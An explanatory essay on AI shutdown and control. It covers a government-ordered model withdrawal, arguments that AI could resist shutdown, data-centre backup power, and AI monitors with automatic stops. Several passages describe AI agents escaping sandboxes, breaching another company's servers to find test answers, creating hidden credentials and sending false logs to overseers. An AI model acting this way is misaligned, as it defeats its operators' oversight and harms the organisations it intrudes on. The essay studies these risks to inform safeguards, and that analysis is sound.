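The essay that grew out of the British foreign ministry's question about unplugging AI lists six properties that make any system hard to stop: it gains power quickly, its growing power or harmful ends go unnoticed, it has built-in redundancy, other things depend on it, it can defend itself, and it spreads.

Both accounts include dependence. The essay usefully divides the case of an AI that runs in other places into redundancy, where people make copies for reliability, and spreading, where the system copies itself. Its point about unnoticed dangers concerns an AI whose own power or aims escape notice. This partly overlaps with the problem of AI-supplied evidence, but an AI that supplies evidence may hide nothing about itself and still be wrong about the system it watches.

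The essay does not separately list the case where a shutdown order has to pass through AI-run systems. Its closest category is defence, which covers weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection, but not ordinary management of a login page. Speed and active defence do not depend on an AI already running infrastructure. As Wiener objected in 1960, a very fast system could do its damage before anyone reached a switch, even one entirely under human control. The essay predicted that the earliest difficulties would come from dependence, emotional as much as economic. The Pentagon's experience supports the economic part of that prediction.

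### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the frontier model Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide within hours of a government order. Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department placed both under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States.

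The government was worried about people misusing the models. Neither model had resisted its operators or acted on its own. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards against helping hackers. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

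Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. After reading the statement, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute to find out when the model would stop working. Willison (2026) recorded a normal reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. His log covers only one customer, and others may have lost access earlier or later.

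Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is the number who could have used it. Far fewer had probably come to rely on it after three days on the market. The company's other models kept running. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign employees of American companies and security teams in partner countries among those affected. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

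Pressure to reverse the order began almost at once. Anthropic said the same night that it was working to restore access. By the following Tuesday, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction, arguing that defenders needed the models to find weaknesses before attackers did, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, disagreed. He pointed out in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that most defenders had never had access to Mythos.

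Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Fortune's (2026) count. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the episode as the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

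This was close to a best case for testing the off-switch, and the Pentagon had none of its advantages with Claude. Outside researchers gave the warning, officials decided on the order and sent it by letter, and the company that received it could withdraw the model from every customer. Anyone outside the company could check the result with a short script. Few people relied on Fable for their work yet, and those who did could move to an older model.

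The withdrawal also exposed weaknesses on the human side. The government had ordered a halt for foreigners, but the only way to do that in time was to shut out everybody, so the stop was more disruptive than intended. People also disagreed sharply about whether the danger justified it. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic disables new models after government calls them a national security concern*, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow said that targeted controls on access could be legitimate but that this one was "highly questionable". The Pentagon's chief information officer publicly supported the order.

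Anthropic objected that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same software flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable imposed a real cost and removed very little of the danger, so the objection fits the cost formula well.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Preparing a replacement can make shutdowns less disruptive. Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to keep a weaker, more trusted system ready to take over whenever they have to stop a dangerous one. This would resemble the requirement that hospitals keep a backup power supply.

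Suppose a company relies on an AI to watch its network for intruders, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of this AI are secretly cooperating to launch an attack. The developer stops the model and sends the company's requests to an older one, using instructions it has already rewritten for that model. The company puts human security staff on call until the developer finds and fixes the fault. Both have already rehearsed the change.

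In the most expensive case above, a shutdown cost $20 billion and worked half the time. If a fallback preserved three-quarters of the value lost in a shutdown, C would fall to $5 billion. The threshold would then fall from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, so operators could shut the system down on much weaker evidence.

Anthropic's customers had only a rough fallback in June. Willison got an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, but his request still failed, and a program written to call Fable would have kept failing until somebody changed it. Since July, Anthropic has automatically sent any request blocked by Fable's safety filters to Opus 4.8. The company built this to prevent misuse, but an emergency fallback would need much the same mechanism.

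The preparation would take much longer elsewhere. If certifying a replacement for a classified military system takes a year or more, the work has to be finished before an emergency begins. The Pentagon's remedy is to use several companies' models, which makes stopping any one of them less disruptive. This would help little if the fault lay in something all the models shared.

The fallback raises a similar concern. Two models from one developer may have learned from much of the same data and may run on the same servers, so one fault could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The proposal suggests weaker AI as a first answer but largely leaves open which replacement would suit each job. For some jobs, it may be ordinary software or people.

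### Why an AI might have a reason to stay on

None of the routes described so far requires an AI that wants to keep running. A separate argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to keep running, whatever its goal.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why a machine might disable its own off-switch, using the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given the robot a fear of death but, as Russell writes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee at most 95 per cent of the time. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, its chance of success rises to nearly 100 per cent. A robot that picks whichever plan is most likely to produce coffee will therefore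 disable the switch.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. He argued that even a machine built to play chess could resist being turned off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. An AI that placed no value on its own survival could still act to preserve itself, because its goal is less likely to be achieved if it no longer exists.

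The argument that an AI would resist shutdown assumes that the AI chooses its actions by their expected results, understands that it could be switched off, and has some means of preventing this. It also assumes that a shutdown would set back the AI's goal. An AI whose only goal is to finish its current sentence has little to gain from staying on afterward. An AI that expects another copy to complete its task equally well also has little to gain, although it would have a reason to protect the copies. If an AI's goal includes obeying shutdown orders, resisting one would defeat that goal.

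Today's language models only partly meet these conditions. Developers train them to imitate text, follow instructions and complete tasks, not to maximise a single built-in goal. Shutdown tests have produced mixed evidence about how they behave in practice.

If an AI had a motive to avoid being switched off, control of infrastructure would give it more ways to do so. It could withhold a warning, delay an order or send a copy of itself elsewhere. It could also make itself more useful, which would be hard to distinguish from doing its job well. Pentagon staff became attached to Claude without any scheme on Claude's part, so growing reluctance to switch an AI off is poor evidence about its motives.

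### What sceptics and pessimists each have to assume

There is a good case that AI cannot easily escape human control, because it depends on people for nearly everything physical. Technicians have to replace failed chips and pumps, and somebody has to deliver fuel for generators. New chips come from factories that need large workforces and suppliers in many countries. An AI that drove these people away would soon be running on failing equipment. Staff can also open a breaker by hand, whatever the control screen shows, and operators can keep manual modes for the systems they hand over to AI.

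All of this is true today, but the kinds of leverage work at very different speeds. A circuit breaker cuts power in a fraction of a second if there is no backup supply, a fuel embargo takes days, and a refusal to supply new chips might take years to matter. Slow measures are enough against an AI that is causing gradual, visible harm, but they do little against one that can finish what it is doing within hours.

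Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on superhuman AI, accept that a superhuman AI would start out vulnerable. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that it would know this better than anyone and plan around it, hiding its intentions while it still needed people. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, it might already be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that computer security is generally poor and that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue.

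To escape shutdown, an AI must have a lasting goal that a shutdown would set back, hide its plans from people and other monitors, and get its weights off-site. It must then find enough chips held by someone who cannot or will not switch them off. If any of these conditions is not met, the plan fails or becomes visible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that all the conditions become easier to meet as AI grows more capable, and that nobody knows in advance when a system will be capable enough to meet them.

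Sceptics have to assume that people will recognise the danger while AI still needs them, and that enough of the people who run the power stations, repair crews and chip factories will agree to act together. They also have to assume that AI will keep depending on people. Robots that maintained data centres, or factories that ran with few staff, would reduce that dependence, and companies have commercial reasons to want both.

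Both sides accept that AI needs people now, but they disagree about whether a clear warning will come before that changes, and about how people would respond to one.

Neither position deals with an AI that is indispensable and has no plans of its own. A breaker in human hands makes a shutdown more likely to work, but doesn't reduce its cost. If a shutdown were certain to work but cost $20 billion, and the harm it could prevent were $100 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of that harm were above 20 per cent. Operators who put the chance at 10 per cent would have good reason to leave the AI on.

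## How hard is it today to cut the power to an AI?

American officials have no fast, lawful way to cut the power to an escaped AI. Even if they cut off the grid, a data centre's own batteries and generators can keep its computers running, as Colgan and colleagues point out in a white paper published at Brown University in October 2026. The researchers studied loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. They left out misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases officials can find an owner and order them to act.

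Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI system that is running on machines people can identify, but whose software no developer can shut down. If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles to cutting its power.

### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order, with cutting the grid supply last because it is the least precise and most costly.

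| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Monitor the AI and detect trouble | Developer or the company using the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
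| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack suitable legal powers |
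| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble on the first two rungs. They write that AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

Who can shut down an AI depends on who controls the machines it runs on. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot stop a copy on someone else's computers. The data-centre operator can switch off those machines or the whole building. If the operator refuses, a court can order it to comply, though that takes time. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route when companies do not act voluntarily, and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

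Disconnecting a site's networks by force is also difficult. A large data centre may have connections to many carriers, and officials would have to reach all of them, because a single remaining connection could keep the agent in contact with the outside world. If every connection were cut, though, the agent could do little further harm to anyone outside the building, even with its computers still running.

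Officials would cut power from the grid only after the other measures had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways those measures could fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. It might be unable to stop a system that is acting on its own. The AI might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or the people in charge might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control.

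Treating these failures as independent would be a mistake, because a capable AI could cause several of them itself, by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or by showing them false monitoring data. Colgan and colleagues therefore see the failure of every earlier measure as the situation a hostile system would try to arrange. If each of the first five measures failed one time in five for unrelated reasons, all five would fail together in only about one in 3,000 emergencies. If an AI had even a 1 per cent chance of making all five fail, that risk would be about thirty times as high.

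### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model for private use and trains it further to carry out commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many companies' computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its machines, so the developer cannot shut the agent down.

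Over several weeks, the agent hacks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than defenders do. Meanwhile, it sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

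The first three measures have now failed, one of them because developers have no commercial reason to run every product that customers build on their models. The data-centre operator could still switch off the firm's machines. It might hesitate, because its customers pay for uninterrupted service, the firm's logs show no sign of trouble, and a mistaken shutdown could bring a lawsuit. A court order would remove most of those worries. Cutting the building's grid supply would affect every other tenant and might leave the agent running. A court order to the operator therefore looks better than a power cut, even in an example designed to show when a power cut might be useful.

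### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power on site, and several uncertainties about the law and the institutions that would have to act.

Locating the agent is difficult partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to work on the same job for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so developers concentrate them in enormous buildings. One of these is Colossus, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, it is bigger than a dozen football fields and, at full power, would use as much electricity in a year as 200,000 American homes.

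Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the copies can be far apart. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, contrasts "training-focused megaprojects" with "more dispersed inference centers", where trained models are run. The sites that could be running a dangerous system are therefore smaller and more numerous than the sites that could have trained it.

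The 96-chip cluster in the London power trial drew roughly 130 kilowatts, and that many modern chips can hold several copies of a large model. In a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, such a cluster would account for about 0.13 per cent of the load. A utility that metered the building would be unlikely to detect the cluster starting or stopping, and a meter cannot show which model the chips are running. Investigators would have to rely on billing records, network traffic and help from cloud companies.

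### What happens when the grid supply stops

A data centre's computers normally keep running when the grid fails. Their first protection is an uninterruptible power supply, which switches to stored energy as soon as the incoming voltage drops. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the main designs. Some data centres use large battery units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put a small 3 or 4 kilowatt unit in each rack of servers. The batteries only have to last through a brief disturbance or until a generator starts, so operators usually size them to run for minutes. A third design uses a heavy flywheel, whose momentum keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

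Diesel generators can then run for days, as long as they have fuel and don't break down. A typical site has many of them. The company Vantage applied for a permit for forty emergency generators at one data centre in Loudoun County, according to a permit file from the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2026). At 2.75 megawatts each, they could supply 110 megawatts.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. By September 2025, the state had issued permits for 5,447 data-centre generators there, totalling more than 13.6 gigawatts, according to The BayNet. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a joint presentation by the regional grid operator and the local utility, puts the maximum load of the county's data centres at about 4.2 gigawatts. The permitted generator capacity is more than three times that load, though companies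 may not have installed every generator they have permits for.

Larger battery systems can replace some of this diesel for short periods. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* cites a county supervisor, Mike Turner, who says traditional systems can run for at most four hours before they need recharging.

On-site gas plants are a bigger obstacle to a power cut, because the data centre may not depend on the grid at all. Vantage began building gas turbines as a main power source in Virginia after the utility, Dominion Energy, told it in 2022 that it might have to wait up to three years for a grid connection. Such turbines can run as long as the pipeline delivers gas. If officials opened the breaker at the nearest substation, the turbines would keep running, and if officials had the gas supply closed, the company would still have its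 diesel generators.

To stop a site that has its own generators, somebody must shut down the generators or cut off their fuel and wait for it to run out. Shutting them down is quicker, but it requires the operator's cooperation or a way into the building. People already inside with the authority to stop the generators could switch off the computers directly, so cutting the grid supply would gain them very little.

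### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Regulators and grid operators have documented several large shifts to backup power in northern Virginia, all accidental.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment tried to put the line back into service three times from each end, causing six drops in voltage over 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. NERC found that the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own protective equipment had moved them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them.

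Many of the data centres used a control that counts voltage drops. Typically, after three drops within a minute, the control switches the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third drop and did not return for hours.

A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when part of a conductor pulled loose from a transmission line. Wharton reports that data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power, the largest such switch that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had experienced. That was more than a fifth of all demand in Dominion's area. The data centres disconnected in two waves, because the first wave raised the grid's voltage and caused more of them to disconnect. According to the preliminary findings, they returned to grid power within 30 minutes. PJM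 also counts an event of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025.

Operators set their equipment to switch to battery this readily because they have little to lose by it. As Power Magazine puts it, "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". The settings make sense for each company, but together they allow a small fault to switch dozens of sites to battery at once.

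In both July events, most of the grid was still live and the data centres could go back to it when they chose. A fire at a Loudoun County substation in the summer of 2025 comes closer to a deliberate power cut, because the data centres it served lost their supply. Turner told Inside Climate News that their diesel generators had to run for four or five days, and the state's environmental regulator reported that the sites used backup power for "several days". Data-centre operators in Virginia have told the state's researchers that nearly all their outages last between one and five hours. The generators still had enough fuel to last until the grid supply returned.

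Officials who cut off many data centres at once would also put the grid at risk. When demand drops suddenly, power stations produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance in July 2026 back within limits. Disconnecting a single 100-megawatt site would be easier, but officials who did not know which building housed the agent might want to disconnect a whole district.

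### Emergency powers that leave the computers on

The people who wrote the rules for the American grid did not plan for an industrial site whose power had to be cut at once, or expect that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) gives this as the main reason for the legal gap. It adds that authorities might eventually get a court order, but too late to stop the agent from copying itself.

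The federal government has emergency powers over electricity. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump recently directed the Department of Energy to use these powers, which are meant for wartime and sudden emergencies, to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants.

Two emergency measures in 2026 dealt with data centres more directly. In January, the Department of Energy allowed data centres in PJM's region to run entirely on their own generators during severe cold. Virginia's environmental regulator could not say how many generators had run, because operators don't have to report it (Inside Climate News, *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*). In October, a federal order authorised a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to backup power if necessary to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US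 to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

Officials can therefore take a data centre off the grid quickly when the aim is to save electricity for everyone else. Its owners have little reason to resist, because generators keep their computers running. An order to stop the computers would have to cover the generators too, and officials would need a way to check that the generators had stopped. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals, such as bills on AI shutdown, for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

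### Electricity as a lever before an emergency

Some people who work on AI safety see energy supply as an underused way to control AI, mainly because of what governments could require before a data centre opens. People can copy a model in minutes and smuggle chips across borders, but they cannot easily hide or move a site that uses hundreds of megawatts. Such a site needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection, which somebody has to approve.

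A regulator could attach conditions to that approval. The operator might have to disclose whether the site will train or run frontier models, and which jobs it can interrupt without endangering a hospital or a bank. It might also have to prove, in regular drills, that staff can shut down the backup supply as well as the grid supply. The drill requirement would remove the main electrical obstacle to a power cut, and the disclosures would help officials find the right building.

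Electricity companies and governments already impose similar conditions for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, can make cryptocurrency miners reduce their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak, with two hours' notice and for up to 300 hours a year. It can also charge customers who requested a connection for another purpose but turn out to be mining. Singapore's government allocates new data-centre capacity through an application process. Two hours' notice might be far too long in an AI emergency, but these rules show that access to electricity can come with obligations about how customers use their computers.

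Cutting the power would work best against the largest sites, and therefore against training. It would have less effect on the smaller sites that run models, on companies that generate their own electricity, and on data centres abroad. Supporters of this approach accept these limits and want it as one safeguard among several, since it would probably fail in different circumstances from controls on chips or software.

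The usefulness of conditions on large grid connections depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. They would cover most of the risk if only a very large deployment could do serious harm, but they would miss a system that could do the same harm with a hundred chips in a rented room. Colgan and colleagues' example is closer to the smaller system, so it supports checks on companies that lease out machines more than it supports checks on new power lines. The two views are compatible, though. A power cut can be a poor emergency tool today because nobody required data centres to prepare for one.

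### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to stop it.

The remaining options for stopping an AI that had already spread around the world are extreme. The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* suggests that stopping one might require "killing the internet, or large parts of it". The RAND scientist Vermeer explored that option, an electromagnetic pulse, and a specialised AI sent against the rogue one in a 2025 paper that he described as preliminary.

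The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground. It can induce damaging currents in power lines and electronics over a wide area. A weapon that exploded 400 kilometres up would have a line of sight to about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole planet would take more than thirty weapons, even if the areas they covered didn't overlap. The pulses would damage power grids, communications and hospital equipment, while some well-shielded computers would probably survive. Governments might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

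Shutting down the global internet would require tens of thousands of separately run networks to cooperate, in countries that may not agree there is an emergency. Copies of the AI would find it much harder to spread or coordinate, but each could keep running on its machine and might reconnect once service returned. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, deliveries and emergency services, and the people hunting for the copies would lose much of their ability to communicate.

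The specialised AI would do the least damage if it worked. Its developers would build it only to find and disable copies of the rogue AI, which would leave the power and the networks on. It would need access to a huge number of computers, many belonging to people who had not agreed to let it in, and it could disable legitimate software by mistake. It would also have to keep up as the rogue AI adapted to it. If it could reach everywhere the rogue AI might hide, people could find the specialised AI just as hard to switch off afterwards.

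## Should one AI operate another AI's off-switch?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI didn't know for more than a week. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got out, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' machines for answers to the test.

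Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, since the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, ran their own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200.

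OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials, and staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. In the meantime, the agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems.

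OpenAI had AI monitors at the time but wasn't running them on these tests. The company is probably right that its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a different kind of incident.

### From paging staff to stopping automatically

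After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended AI monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several layers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. On average, the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

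If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and must stop the agent if they are still unsure, which is a sensible default. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so a dangerous agent could run for an hour even if everyone follows the rules.

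Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI told two House Democrats its engineers were working on automatic shutdown, the company's eventual goal for severe cases. The technical report describes an intermediate step, in which software would end a test if the people it paged did not respond quickly.

A second incident showed that a fast alarm is not enough. On 20 September, an agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI paused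 its most capable models again and abandoned training the model involved. By then, two members of Congress had responded to the July breach with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitor that finds a problem can alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To pause a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores recent permissions for a short time.

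Control Room is fail-safe. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the models stop because the software refuses every request until the service is working again. An AI monitor at OpenAI can already decide to stop a research job and order the stop, which ordinary software then carries out. Stopping one job is a much smaller decision than withdrawing a model from service.

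OpenAI applies a similar monitor to some of its customers' agents. Its *Misalignment monitoring* tells customers that the monitor can end a conversation by itself, can miss problems, and can flag legitimate work. The agent keeps working while the monitor checks its actions, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor stops the agent, and stopping does not undo it. Anthropic has been more cautious about automatic shutdown. Axios reports that Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can detect sabotage, and that its monitors can delay a risky action and alert staff.

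### Speed, numbers and working hours

The July alert reached OpenAI shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based, and the September incident also happened on a Sunday. Software avoids the problems of having people on duty at all hours. Keeping one person at a desk all week takes at least five people working up to 40 hours each, plus cover for illness and holidays, and the person on duty at five in the morning may not be the one who understands the system.

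The volume of work is a stronger argument for AI monitors. Suppose a company's agents work through a million sessions a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes to read each one. The company would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to read everything once. In practice, it can use AI to read the sessions or have people read a small sample. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July in which agents under test took unauthorised actions online. A company that relied on people to read the logs would probably have missed most of these incidents.

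Speed is another reason to let one AI operate another's off-switch. An agent can send thousands of commands in the time it takes someone to find a laptop and log in, and a second AI can at least work at the same pace. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, because safeguards that depend on people will not keep up as the models improve.

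The need for speed is a reason to make the stop automatic, but an automatic stop doesn't have to use AI. The agent in September should not have had any internet access, so a fixed rule could have ended the run at the first outside connection, without any judgement about what the agent was thinking.

### What stock exchanges do

For decades, stock exchanges have used fixed rules to halt trading automatically. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. These two halts do not apply near the end of the day. If the fall reaches 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. The circuit breakers halted trading four times in March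 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

Halts can also be very short. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, largely through automated trading. Regulators found that a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Selling eased during the pause, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. The pause did traders little harm, and a committee could not have met in time to order it.

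China fared worse with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities dropped the rule that same week. Many observers blamed the rule for the falls, because investors who saw a halt approaching hurried to sell before it began. An automatic stop can change the behaviour of whatever it is meant to control, and an AI agent that can predict a stop might also hurry to act before it.

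Restarting causes trouble too. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. The pauses made some funds harder to price, because traders could not see the current value of the shares the funds held. Regulators and exchanges later changed the procedure for reopening.

Trading halts are a good precedent for letting a machine stop something without asking a person first, but a weaker one for letting an AI decide when to do so. A halt depends on a single number that everyone can check, the level of a share index, and its effect and duration are set in advance. An AI monitor has to judge whether thousands of lines of reasoning and commands amount to something dangerous, and nobody can list in advance what it will flag. The AI being monitored might also try to disguise what it is doing, which a share index cannot do.

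### A thousand wrong stops a day

Dangerous sessions are rare, so most of the sessions that even an accurate monitor stops will be harmless. Suppose a company runs a million AI sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each day it would stop about 9 dangerous sessions and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Sessions | Stopped | Left running |
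| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 stopped sessions are dangerous. The monitor's error rate on harmless sessions would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110,000 for wrong stops to be no more common than right ones. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce wrong stops, but it would usually also make the monitor miss more dangerous sessions.

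Whether a thousand wrong stops are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. By the same reasoning as in the cost formula for shutdowns, stopping every flagged session is worthwhile if the average harm from a dangerous session is more than about 110 times the harm from a wrong stop. That condition is easy to meet if a wrong stop delays a spreadsheet by ten minutes, but much harder if it interrupts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records. A company that had a thousand expensive interruptions every day would also be tempted to turn the monitor off.

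People could review every stopped session, though not the full million. At ten minutes each, this would take about 21 reviewers a day. The monitor could pause a session at once, and a person could then decide whether to let it continue. This keeps most of the speed and makes a wrong stop much less harmful.

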